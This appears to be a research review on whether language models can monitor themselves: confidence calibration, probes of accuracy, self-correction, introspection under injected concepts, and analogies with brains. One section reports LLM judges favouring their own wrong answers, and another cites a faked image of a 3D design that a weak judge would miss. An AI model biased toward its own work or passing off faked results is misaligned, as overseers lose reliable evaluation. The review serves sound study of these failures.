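GPT-5.2's most common confidence score was 95, and 85% of its answers with that score were right. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence score of 100 on 68% of questions and got 79% of those right. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 8 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 15 for Gemini. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, whose calibration may differ.

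Gemini got 78% of all the questions right, so a score of 100 was almost no help in telling whether an answer was correct. But Dai and Wang report a type 2 area of 0.79 for Gemini, where 0.5 means that confidence carries no information. These figures are inconsistent, because if more than two-thirds of the answers received the top score and were barely more accurate than average, the area could not be much above 0.57. The raw counts clearly show the clustering at the top score, but the study's estimates of how informative the scores are need more caution.

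Dai and Wang also changed the scale. When they raised the lowest possible score from 0 to 60, the models' scores bunched even more tightly near the top instead of spreading over the new range. When the scale ran from 3 to 38, one model gave scores well outside it on 21% of questions. Most scores were still multiples of five. If the scores simply reported an internal estimate, they should have adapted better to the new scales, so they seem to depend partly on which numbers the models habitually write.

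### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

A model's stated confidence score might be poor because the model has no useful internal signal or because it has never learned to report one. Training can help separate these possibilities. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict, before answering a question, whether they would get it right. *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudever, 2026) uses a similar design to find out what such training teaches.

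Researchers tested ten fairly small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. The models answered without writing out any reasoning. The researchers measured a model's accuracy on each question as the probability it gave to the correct option. They then trained a copy of each model to predict that accuracy, using a probe, a simple formula that turns the copy's internal state into a number between 0 and 1. The training and test questions came from different topics.

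Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the predictions of the probe, which reads the models' internal state, had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy. The correlation improved in all ten models, but training may not account for all of the improvement, because the researchers also switched from stated confidence to the probe. They had no better baseline, since an untrained probe produces arbitrary numbers.

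Yax and colleagues then compared the predictions with another quantity, output consistency, which is high when the model puts most of its probability on one option:

output consistency = 1 − H / log M

H is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the options, and M is the number of options. With four options, consistency and accuracy can relate in several ways:

| What the model does | Probability of correct option | Probabilities of wrong options | Accuracy | Output consistency |
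|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the correct option | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hesitates between two options | 0.5 | 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Guesses | 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Always picks the same wrong option | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the top three rows, more consistent answers are also more likely to be right. The last row is an exception, because the model gives the same wrong answer every time, so asking the question 20 times would not reveal the error. If the model's confidence follows its consistency, it will be as sure of this answer as of one it knows.

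The trained models often behaved this way. When Yax and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions and tested it on other medical topics, its confidence correlated at 0.94 with the consistency of its answers and at 0.81 with their accuracy. It was far too confident on many questions that it reliably got wrong. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate for guessing, even on the many questions where its real accuracy was lower. First-order models of human confidence have a similar lower limit.

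On arithmetic, by contrast, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The arithmetic test questions were much closer to the training questions than the medical ones were, and Yax and colleagues think the model had learned which kinds of sum it tends to get wrong. When they tested arithmetic-trained models on science or medicine, confidence again followed consistency. Across all 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely confidence matched consistency rather than accuracy.

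The more accurate predictions may involve less self-monitoring, because an outside observer who had seen a model's results on thousands of sums could also learn which ones it gets wrong. The model has to use something about its own state to track consistency. The copies learned to do this early in training. When the probe read from the middle of the network instead of the end, it could still track consistency but largely lost the ability to track accuracy, so it was not just reading the final answer probabilities.

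Yax and colleagues suggest that some confident errors may be impossible to detect through self-monitoring. Models learn from text that contains mistakes, so they may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. People may face the same problem. In a 2021 study by Caziot and Mamassian, people's confidence in what they saw reflected the consistency of their answers more than their accuracy. To discover this kind of mistake, a person or model needs new evidence, such as a reference book or a different way of working out the answer. The models that Yax and colleagues tested had no chance to gather any, so the results may not apply to larger models that reason at length or look things up.

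### Why meta-d′/d′ does not work for open questions

People mostly ask chatbots open questions, which have no list of answers to choose from. Some researchers have used metacognitive efficiency (meta-d′/d′) to judge a model's confidence in its answers to such questions. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, argues that this ratio is not well defined for open questions and replaces it in a study that originally relied on it.

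To calculate d′, a researcher needs two kinds of stimulus and two possible responses. The question "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" has one correct answer and many wrong ones, so there are no hits or false alarms to count.

Researchers can still calculate d′ by treating correct and incorrect answers as the two stimuli and high confidence as the response. A model that is highly confident in 60 of 80 correct answers and 5 of 20 incorrect ones has a d′ of about 1.35. This d′ measures how well the model's confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, not how well the model knows the facts. A meta-d′ calculated from the same data will be nearly equal, so the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ will be close to 1 whatever the model knows. Cacioli found that the small differences between models' ratios mostly reflected the shapes of their confidence distributions.

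The same problem affects Dai and Wang's advice to use a scale from 0 to 20, which is based on ratios calculated from confidence and correctness in a similar way. GPT-5.2's ratio, for example, rose from 0.92 to 0.95 with the shorter scale. The shorter scale may still be better, but these ratios cannot show that it is.

Servajean and Servajean avoided the problem by using tasks with two possible answers. When judging whether sentences were positive or negative, two of their three models were right less than half the time on the answers they gave the lowest confidence rating. The models gave this rating on fewer than 2% of trials. The low accuracy could mean that the models detected their own errors, but a bias towards one answer could also produce it. If a model says "negative" even when the evidence slightly favours "positive", its least certain answers will often be wrong.

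### What Cacioli's corrected results show

For open questions, Cacioli instead measures how much a model's confidence reduces uncertainty about whether its answer is correct:

metacognitive information = I(correctness; confidence) / H(correctness)

H is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before considering confidence, and I is the amount by which confidence reduces it. If 80 of 100 answers are right, the initial uncertainty is 0.72 bits. In the example above, 60 of the 65 high-confidence answers are right, as are 20 of the 35 low-confidence ones. Knowing which group an answer belongs to lowers the average uncertainty to 0.60 bits, a reduction of about 17%. The measure doesn't require two stimuli or bell curves, but unlike meta-d′/d′, it doesn't compare the model with an ideal observer.

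Cacioli tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 8,000 factual questions from two collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Each model answered every question at seven settings of temperature, which controls how randomly it picks its words. This gave 224,000 trials. Confidence was the average log-probability of the answer. At one middle setting, the results were:

| Model | Correct on TriviaQA | Uncertainty removed, TriviaQA | Uncertainty removed, Natural Questions |
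|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (base) | 47.8% | 30.0% | 14.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 56.0% | 20.6% | 8.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.4% | 26.3% | 15.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 62.7% | 15.1% | 10.8% |

Earlier versions of the study claimed that less accurate models monitored themselves better. The July 2026 version withdraws this claim because the marking program often failed to recognise a correct answer inside a longer sentence, so it underestimated the accuracy of models that wrote long answers. It missed 53% of one model's correct answers but only 26% of another's. Fixing this raised Mistral's accuracy on TriviaQA by 13 points. Mistral had seemed to have the lowest accuracy and the most informative confidence of the four models, but after the correction its confidence ranked third.

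After the correction, the rank correlation between accuracy and metacognitive information was −0.80 on TriviaQA and zero on Natural Questions. With only four models, a correlation of 0.80 or stronger, positive or negative, would occur by chance a third of the time. The study therefore gives no good reason to think that knowing more makes a model's confidence either more or less informative.

Reviews that cite the earlier versions still contain the errors. Liu and colleagues, for example, use the old ratios as evidence that post-training may harm self-monitoring on scientific questions, and repeat the advice to prefer models with high ratios. Even the corrected figures are provisional, because in a further check people judged that 18% of the answers the improved program still rejected were correct, and this rate differed between models.

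Some of the findings did hold up. In all four models, confidence was least informative on questions about science and technology. A higher temperature lowered accuracy but hardly changed how informative confidence was in three of the four. The probabilities were also useful for filtering answers. Keeping only the more confident half of the base Llama model's TriviaQA answers raised accuracy from 48% to 74%. Gemma's accuracy rose from 63% to 80%, a smaller gain that is consistent with its less informative confidence.

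These gains show that the models' word probabilities carry information about their errors, but not that the models can use it, because the researcher did the sorting. Cacioli acknowledges that the average log-probability also partly reflects how predictable the wording is.

### Finding mistakes in one's own work

A model that could use such a signal should be able to review its answers and correct them. In an early test in 2023, Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to check its answers to school mathematics problems without telling it which were wrong. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% because it changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse.

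*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models are worse at correcting themselves than at correcting others by placing identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. The 14 open models without special training in reasoning often corrected an error in the user's message but continued without correcting it when it was in their own answer. The average "blind spot", roughly the share of corrections lost when the error was in the model's answer instead of the user's message, was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced these blind spots by 89%.

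The models could evidently recognise most of the errors but usually did not correct them. Tsui suggests that this failure comes from training text, since people rarely publish a mistake followed by its correction. Models trained to reason at length get more practice at correcting errors, because a correction can earn them a reward. However, Tsui inserted the errors into the answers, so the models had not made them. A model's own mistake may come from a false belief, and a model with that belief would probably miss the mistake in anyone's work.

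When developers use models as judges to compare answers, a judge that often picks its own wrong answers may be biased towards its own work, or it may be unable to identify the right answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* tries to separate these explanations by comparing how often a judge picks its own wrong answers with how often it picks wrong answers from other models of similar ability. Suppose a judge picks its own wrong answer 40% of the time and a similar model's wrong answer 35% of the time. Only the 5-point difference suggests a bias towards its own work.

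*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) applied this correction to 11 models. On a set of mathematics problems, it removed almost all of the apparent self-preference on average, and all of it in five models. Qwen2.5-72B had the largest remaining preference, at 20%, down from 54%. On multiple-choice knowledge questions, however, seven of the 11 models still significantly preferred their own answers. Much of the apparent bias is therefore due to ignorance, but some models do seem to favour their own work.

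Yang, Hu and colleagues tested 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) and found that more advanced models were not reliably less biased towards their own answers and could be more so, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026). A judge can be biased even without recognising its own writing, because labelling a text as the judge's own or as another's can itself shift the verdict, according to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026).

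Work by the most capable models still needs careful checking. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. The models included the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, but none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

A model may miss faults in the work it judges even if it isn't biased, because judging work can require the same skills as doing it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the example of a faked image of a 3D design. To catch the fake, a judge has to open the project and inspect its shapes, so a model that can't reliably operate the design software will miss the problem, whoever made the image.

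## Model size, training and wiring as causes of introspective ability

The models in the injection experiments differ in size, in training and sometimes in design, often all at once. When Claude Opus 4.1 detects an injected concept and a small model does not, any of these differences could be the reason. To find out which, a researcher has to change one and hold the others fixed. Researchers have done this well for training, partly for size, and hardly at all for wiring, meaning the paths that signals can take through a network.

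### Size within one family

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, from July 2026, comes closest to a controlled test of how model size affects introspection on injected concepts. The researchers tested three Llama models (1, 3 and 8 billion parameters) and three Gemma models (2, 4 and 26 billion). Injections had made a small Llama more likely to answer "yes" to any question, so they used two tasks in which a bias towards "yes" cannot help. In the first, they injected a concept into one of several sentences and asked the model which one. In the second, they injected a concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked which injection was stronger.

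Scores mostly rose with size. In the task of comparing strengths, the three Gemma models scored about 85%, 90% and 95% on abstract concepts, from smallest to largest, where guessing would score 50%. In the task of picking out the sentence, the smallest Llama model did no better than guessing (20%), while the two larger ones scored about 65% and 88%.

These scores come from each model's best combination of layer and injection strength, and averages over all combinations are far lower. In a version with ten sentences, where guessing gives 10%, the three Llama models averaged 9.6%, 14.4% and 16.8%, and the two larger ones both reached 100% at their best settings. The failure at 1 billion parameters appears in both versions, but the evidence for steady growth above that size is weaker. The largest Gemma also uses only about 4 billion of its 26 billion parameters for each token, so it stores more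 than the 4-billion model without doing much more computation.

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of model sizes in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*. They gave Qwen3 models the same question with different introductions. In one pair, the introduction told the model that it was either a mathematical expert or a small model that often made mistakes. They then used a simple probe to identify, from the model's internal state, which introduction it had read. Across six such contrasts, average accuracy was 63% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 85% at 14 billion and about 100% at 30 and 235 billion. Llama-4-Scout, with 109 billion, averaged only 74%, but its six scores are all multiples of one seventh (5/7, 6/7 and so on), so each may come from only seven test items.

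The large rise within Qwen3 probably doesn't reflect better self-monitoring. The introductions used different words, so the probe could succeed by detecting what the model had just read. In the 30-billion-parameter model, the probe identified one contrast perfectly after the first layer. The experiment also shows only that an outside probe can find the information, not that the model can report it.

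### Size across different models

Lindsey found that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable of nine released Claude models, were the best at detecting injected concepts. Among the other seven, performance did not strongly follow capability. Lindsey describes the set of models as not well controlled, because they differ in many ways besides capability.

The models differed less in some of Lindsey's other tests. In one, Lindsey injected an unrelated concept while a model read a sentence. The model had to name the concept in one trial and copy the sentence exactly in another. The two Opus models again did best, but every model did well above chance. Lindsey also tested versions of the same base models with post-training that discouraged refusals. Some older models did better in these versions, and others claimed to detect thoughts when there were none. Size cannot explain these differences,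 since each pair of versions shares a base model.

In their survey, Liu and colleagues report a consistent association between model size and metacognitive ability, but they warn that the data points are few. The data come mostly from models with fewer than 9 billion parameters or from large commercial models of undisclosed size, and the studies used different tasks.

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, provide some counterexamples. In a study by Sha and colleagues that the survey describes, the most accurate of these models did not always have the most informative confidence. In some model families, the smallest model's confidence was the most informative. Sha and colleagues suggest that long reasoning helps a model find the answer but makes the answer harder to evaluate. Their tasks all involved manipulating digits, so the pattern may not hold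 for other kinds of task.

In the task of finding an injection among ten tokens, Zou and colleagues measured average accuracies of 54% for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, 44% for a Llama with 8 billion and 66% for a Gemma with 12 billion. The Llama did worse than the Qwen despite being twice its size. It also gave more false alarms, correctly answering "none" on 63% of trials without an injection, compared with 89% for the Qwen.

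A test of self-prediction gives no clear order by size either. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, introduced a set of four tasks called Introspect-Bench. Without reasoning first, a model has to:

- predict a particular word of the answer it would give to a question
- predict which side of an ethical dilemma it would take after reasoning at length
- identify which of several versions of a question led to one of its answers
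- guess a secret word from clues it wrote itself.

Of the ten models in the results, Hermes 4 405B had the lowest average score, at 56%, and Llama 3.3 70B was near the top at 67%. These averages are hard to interpret because nearly every model scored above 90% on the clues, and because Qwen3-235B comes fourth in the table even though Naphade and colleagues describe it as much worse than the others at predicting itself.

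Their comparison between models is more useful. On average, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it (p = 0.021), which suggests that a model has some information about itself that outsiders lack. But that information need not be a record of the model's own state, because a model can predict its answer by starting to work it out.

### Preference training

The evidence on training is much cleaner because OLMo-3.1-32B's developers have released copies of the model saved after each stage of training. All the copies have the same architecture and 32 billion parameters. The first was trained only to predict text. The next was also trained to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning). Preference training followed, and then reinforcement learning.

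In preference training, each example contains a chosen answer and a rejected one. The usual method, direct preference optimization, reduces this quantity:

loss = −log σ(β[log(p(chosen)/p₀(chosen)) − log(p(rejected)/p₀(rejected))])

p is the model's probability for an answer, p₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made before this stage, β is a positive constant, and σ(x) is 1/(1 + exp(−x)). If training doubles the probability of both answers, the bracket stays at zero, so there is no improvement. The same change would be an improvement under supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answer. Preference training therefore teaches the model what distinguishes the two answers.

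*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports concept-injection tests on all these copies. The first two could not tell injected trials from control trials, and they often claimed to detect a thought when the researchers had injected nothing. After preference training, false alarms fell to about zero, while the model still detected a moderate share of injections.

The researchers then briefly trained the copy that had completed only supervised fine-tuning themselves, using 5,000 preference pairs. The score below is the detection rate on injected trials minus the false-alarm rate on control trials. A negative score means the model claimed to detect a thought more often when none had been injected.

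| Training | Detections minus false alarms (percentage points) | Injected concepts detected and named |
|---|---|---|
| Standard preference training | +14.4 | 7.0% |
| Preference training without the frozen copy | +12.8 | 5.8% |
| Shuffled preferences | +0.6 | 3.6% |
| Chosen answers alone | −13.5 | 4.6% |
| Rejected answers alone | −16.2 | 4.6% |
| Reversed preferences | −21.8 | 1.0% |

The stated uncertainties are between 1.6 and 3.6 points, so the main differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Even when the researchers skipped supervised fine-tuning and applied preference training directly to the base model, the score was +8.4. The subject of the preference pairs mattered less, since training on any single subject gave a positive score, from +3.8 to +14.9.

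This is strong evidence that size and architecture are not enough, at least for this test. What the training added is less clear. The model trained on chosen answers alone detected and named 4.6% of injected concepts, slightly more than the developers' own preference-trained copy (3.5%), but it also said "yes" when there was nothing to detect. Preference training may have created the detection circuit, which the researchers did not find in base models, or it may have taught the model to say "no" reliably unless a signal that was already present overrode that answer. Asking the earlier copies to locate an injection would help decide between these explanations, because a general tendency to say "yes" would not affect the result.

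Post-training can also teach a model to deny having internal states, which hides some of its introspective ability. In Gemma3-27B, the researchers trained a single list of numbers to add to the model's internal state. This raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts not used in training, without meaningfully increasing false alarms. Because this is a very small change to a model with 27 billion parameters, the model probably already had most of the machinery for detection.

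Detection also depends on the format of the conversation. Gemma detected injections best in the assistant format it had learned in post-training. When the question was part of a story or a dialogue between two named characters, it often reported thoughts that nobody had injected.

### Teaching models to report their states

Researchers can also train the ability directly. In *Training Introspective Behavior*, Fonseca Rivera (2025) trained DeepSeek-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, to detect and name injected concepts. Before training, it did so on one of 240 trials. The training used 40 concepts, each injected at only the last token of the question, so the model had to carry the information forward while it wrote its answer. For half the examples, the right answer was that it detected nothing.

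On 20 new concepts at the weakest injection strength, the trained model detected 95% and correctly named 85%. At the strongest, it still detected 95% but named only 55%, often because it repeated itself. It gave no false alarms on 60 control trials. This is only limited reassurance, because no concept was injected in those trials, so they could differ only in the wording of the question and by chance.

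This small model did far better than Claude Opus 4.1, which succeeded on about 20% of trials in a similar test without such training. A model therefore doesn't need to be very large to report injected concepts. But Fonseca Rivera acknowledges that the model may have learned only to translate patterns of activity into words. As with the models that learned to predict their own accuracy, a better score doesn't show how much self-monitoring the training taught.

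*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* also describes training the three Llama models to identify which sentence contained an injection. The averages below are for choosing among ten sentences, where guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 9.6% | 60.6% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 14.4% | 34.7% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 16.8% | 28.3% |

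The smallest model went from worst to best, so the failure at 1 billion parameters was not a fixed limit. This doesn't mean that small models learn introspection more easily, because the researchers used the same numerical strengths for all three models, and the same strength may disturb a larger model less.

The type of training mattered. Training with random noise instead of concept vectors raised the smallest model's average to only 14.9%, and always injecting at the same layer raised it to 28.2%. In the best case, training also raised that model's average on the strength-comparison task from 30.2% to 52.2%. Guessing gives 50%, so the trained model was on average barely better than chance, although the researchers count the gain as a skill carried over to a new task.

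All of these experiments use states that researchers put into the models. For a more natural case, Singh and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Plunkett and colleagues examined how GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini weigh features when choosing between options. After the models had learned new weights, their reports of the weights correlated with their choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Training on examples of accurate reports raised these correlations to 0.74 and 0.75. It also raised the correlations for weights the models already had, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70.

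But those weights are stable habits, and a model can know its habits without detecting what is happening inside it during one answer. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) has the same limitation. It describes small sets of added parameters that train models to report behaviours they picked up in earlier training, and leaves open whether this counts as introspection in the strict sense.

Naphade and colleagues found that some self-prediction can appear without any training on self-reports. They taught Qwen3-8B to respond to 500 questions with words picked at random from a list of 50. The model then became better at answering "What will my first word likely be?" But a simple explanation is that the link the model had learned between each question and its word would also produce the right prediction.

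### Loops, running states and added modules

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a standard transformer cannot truly introspect in a single pass because its signals flow only one way, whereas true introspection would require it to simulate itself simulating itself, to any depth. This definition is very demanding, since noticing an unusual state may take only one comparison. The injection experiments suggest that standard transformers can make that comparison.

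A looped transformer sends its internal state through the same layers several times before it produces a token, which lets late layers affect earlier ones. If one-way wiring limits self-monitoring, loops should help. Chen, Liu and Shao (2026) tested this in *Loop as a Bridge* by running Ouro, a family of looped models, with one to eight loops. The parameters stay the same, so this comes closest to testing wiring alone.

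The models detected injected concepts better as the number of loops rose, after correction for false alarms. But they mostly detected injections made near the last loop, and they became better at naming a concept only when it was injected in the last loop. They did not seem to track their states throughout. Extra loops also add computation, so even the improvement in detection might not be due to the feedback.

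Chen and colleagues also asked the models to judge whether answers were safe or mathematically correct. With more loops, the models' stated judgments became more accurate, but a probe became slightly worse at reading the correct judgment from their internal state. The gap between what the models represented and what they reported therefore narrowed partly because their internal state held slightly less information about the correct judgment.

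In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) compared an Ouro model with another looped model (Huginn) and a standard Qwen model. In one test, they injected a concept unrelated to what the model was doing and checked whether it became the model's top answer. In another, they replaced a concept the model was about to say and checked whether the new one appeared among its five most likely words.

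| | Ouro-2.6B | Huginn-0125 | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2.6 billion | 3.5 billion | 27 billion |
| Layers | 48, used four times | 4-layer core used 16 times, plus 4 used once | 64, each used once |
| Training on intermediate outputs | After every loop | None | None |
| Unrelated concept became top answer | 31% | 0% | 0% |
| Replacement concept in top five | 80% | 98% | 69% |

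Ouro, the smallest of the three models, was the only one that could report an unrelated concept, so size evidently did not explain the result. Loops alone were not enough either, since Huginn also has them and failed. Wang and Reid attribute Ouro's success to its training, which requires a usable output after every loop. This is plausible but only a hypothesis, because there was one model of each kind and the three also differ in size, training data and layout. Qwen's failure may be specific to this test, since other Qwen models have detected injections in other experiments.

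Wang and Reid's other results may explain why Ouro misses early injections. When they changed a concept only in the second loop, the new answer typically ranked seventh among the model's most likely words by the end of that loop. In failed trials, it then fell to 44th by the end of the fourth loop, and the original answer returned to first place because the later loops had worked it out again from the text. A loop can therefore correct a disturbance without leaving anything for the model to report, much as people correct typing errors without noticing.

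State-space models are wired to carry forward a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier position. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) reports experiments on several of them, including three generations of the Mamba model. In Mamba-3, editing only the running summary put a target concept among the five most likely words on 662 of 728 trials, compared with at most 10 for random edits of the same size. This shows that the summary can affect the model's output, but not that the model can detect when someone has changed the summary.

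Some designers have added parts intended for self-monitoring. In their survey, Liu and colleagues mention the State Stream Transformer and SAGE-nano, a model with 4 billion parameters and extra components that work backwards through its reasoning. They say such designs generally maintain or improve reasoning, but the empirical support can be limited. Better reasoning is also weak evidence of self-monitoring, because extra components can improve answers in other ways.

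None of these studies holds size, training and computation fixed while changing only the wiring, so a controlled test is still missing.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

Researchers could train models with 1, 3, 10 and 30 billion parameters in each of three designs (standard, looped and state-space) on the same text. They could then post-train two copies of each model using the same chosen answers. One copy would only imitate those answers, and the other would also be trained to contrast them with rejected ones. This would produce 24 models. Looped models do more computation per parameter, so each would also need to be paired with a standard model that uses the same amount of computation.

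In the injection test, the model would have to say which of several positions the researchers had changed, if any. They would set the strength of the injection relative to each model's normal activity, as Zou and colleagues did, and report both the average and the peak result across settings. To test a natural state such as hesitation, they could give each model two-choice questions, adjust the difficulty until it was right about 75% of the time, and measure how well its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. A second model would try to predict the errors from the same questions and answers. The first model's confidence would suggest access to its own internal states only if it predicted the errors better than the second model did.

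If scores rose with size in every design, that would suggest that size is a cause. A difference in scores between the two kinds of post-training at every size would suggest that training is a cause, and a difference between otherwise matched models with different designs would suggest that wiring is. The causes could also interact. For example, preference training might have no effect on a model with 1 billion parameters but a large effect on one with 30 billion.

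Researchers could test whether a loop itself carries the signal by injecting a concept while replacing the loop's feedback with feedback recorded in a trial without an injection. If the model then failed to detect the injection but still answered ordinary questions well, detection in that model would depend on the feedback.

Training two dozen models from scratch would be expensive, but part of the experiment could start with existing ones. The OLMo comparison needed only one pass through 5,000 preference pairs. The researchers confirmed the effect of preference training in one other model, Gemma3-27B, which is almost as large as the OLMo model. Repeating the comparison on models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters would show whether preference training has the same effect in small models.

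## Whether evidence from brains carries over to transformers

Without a controlled comparison of designs, people often argue about what transformers can do by analogy with brains. The argument usually runs like this:

1. Damage to a particular circuit impairs a particular kind of self-monitoring in people.
2. So the human brain needs that circuit for that kind of self-monitoring.
3. Any other system needs what the human brain needs.
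4. Transformers lack the circuit.
5. So transformers cannot monitor themselves in that way.

The first premise holds for some abilities. For example, damage near the front of the cingulate cortex removed most of the fast error signal in Maier and colleagues' patients. The premise is less secure for confidence, since one group of patients with anterior prefrontal damage was impaired and another seemed normal. Even good lesion evidence leaves the other premises uncertain.

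### What a lesion can show

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested neuroscience methods on a machine that engineers already understand. They used a simulation of the 3,510-transistor processor from an early Atari games console. They removed each transistor in turn and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two.

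Jonas and Kording call it grossly misleading to conclude that the chip has a "Donkey Kong transistor", because each transistor belongs to some simple component, such as a circuit that adds numbers, that one game needs and another does not. A double dissociation would not justify the conclusion either. If removing one transistor stops only Donkey Kong and removing another stops only Space Invaders, the two games depend on partly different components, but neither component performs a function specific to games. Similarly, brain damage that impairs confidence but spares decisions doesn't show that the lost tissue computes confidence.

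The comparison is somewhat unfair to lesion studies. Jonas and Kording think their results would have meant more if the chip had repeated a single operation. Confidence studies come closer to that condition by keeping accuracy equal across groups. A brain lesion is also more like removing a whole graphics chip than a single transistor, and Jonas and Kording accept that removing a part that large might reveal a rough division of labour. Their study therefore casts more doubt on claims about what a brain region does than on the claim that the brain needs that region.

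But even a perfect lesion study shows only what one system relies on. The original arcade version of Donkey Kong ran on a different processor, so the game doesn't need any particular transistor in the Atari. The human brain evolved from earlier brains, so it may depend on a circuit for self-monitoring because of that history rather than because every self-monitoring system needs that circuit.

### When damage hides what a part does

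A system can also keep working after it loses a part that normally matters. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer in a language model, another layer often compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation after removing single attention heads from models of various families and sizes. The repair was incomplete, varied a lot between prompts, and sometimes overshot. One cause is that a transformer rescales its internal state to a standard size just before producing its output. If removing a head shrinks the state from 10 units to 9, the rescaling amplifies the other components' contributions by about 11%. Another cause is that some neurons normally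 cancel part of what earlier components have written, and they cancel less once the head's output is gone.

Neither process requires the model to detect that anything is missing, so self-repair is not evidence of self-monitoring. But it makes experiments harder to interpret. Suppose a head adds 2 points to the score of the right answer, but later components make up 1.2 of those points when the head is removed. An experimenter who removes the head and looks only at the final score will see a drop of 0.8 and underestimate the head's normal contribution by 60%.

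The same caution applies to patients such as PR, who had a normal confidence score after losing the anterior prefrontal cortex on both sides. His score doesn't show that the region did nothing before his tumour. Language models compensate for damage within a single pass and without any learning, whereas researchers often assume that a brain needs weeks or years. Normal performance immediately after damage therefore isn't proof that the lost part was unused either.

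### The material, the wiring and the problem

In the 1960s, the philosopher Hilary Putnam made famous an objection to generalising from the human brain to every other system. He argued that physically different systems can have the same mental state or perform the same function, an idea called multiple realisability. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) illustrates when this holds. A simulated hurricane gets nothing wet, because a hurricane depends on water and wind, but a simulated calculator really does add, because adding depends only on the pattern of operations. The paper leaves open whether consciousness is more like the hurricane or the calculator. Self-monitoring, if it means registering facts about one's own processing or performance, is like adding and needs no particular tissue. Evidence that birds and bees can judge their own chances of success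 without a layered cortex supports this.

*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) points out that multiple realisability does not mean that every pattern of connections can perform every function efficiently, reliably or at all. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) calls a function "medium-flexible" if different materials can perform it, and "multiply realisable" if one material can perform it in different ways. Transformers run on silicon instead of neurons, but whether their connections allow the necessary computation matters more.

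Some requirements carry over from brains to transformers because any system that monitors itself must meet them. Fleming and Daw showed with their models that a system can catch its own errors only if it can compare its first signal with a second one that doesn't contain all the same errors.

Suppose a system answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 80 right, and then checks every answer with a second attempt that is also 80% accurate. If the errors on the two attempts are independent, the second attempt will contradict 16 of the 20 wrong answers and 16 of the 80 right ones. Disagreement raises the chance that the original answer was wrong from 20% to 50%, and agreement lowers it to about 6%. If the second attempt repeats every mistake, the check catches none of them.

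This is true of both transformers and brains, but the two can meet the requirement in different ways. A brain might keep accumulating evidence after it responds. A language model might look up the answer, work it out by another method, or compare a word on the page with its stored prediction. The argument from brains is therefore fairly strong about the information a monitor needs but weak about any specific circuit.

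### Self-monitoring as a sign of consciousness

Some theories of consciousness take the argument further by requiring self-monitoring of a certain form. Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, turned several such theories into a checklist of 14 "indicator properties" for AI systems. Their working assumption is computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. (They leave out integrated information theory because it rejects this view.) Five of the indicators come from theories that require the system to represent its own states:

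| Indicator | What the system should have |
|---|---|
| HOT-1 | Perception that can also arise from imagination, expectation or noise |
| HOT-2 | Monitoring that distinguishes reliable perceptions from noise |
| HOT-3 | General beliefs that guide its actions and that it readily updates when its monitoring calls for it |
| HOT-4 | Sparse and smooth coding, in which few neurons represent each quality and similar qualities have similar codes |
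| AST-1 | A predictive model of its own attention that helps to control it |

According to higher-order theories (HOT), a mental state is conscious only if the system in some way monitors or represents that state. In attention schema theory (AST), the brain builds a simplified model of its own attention.

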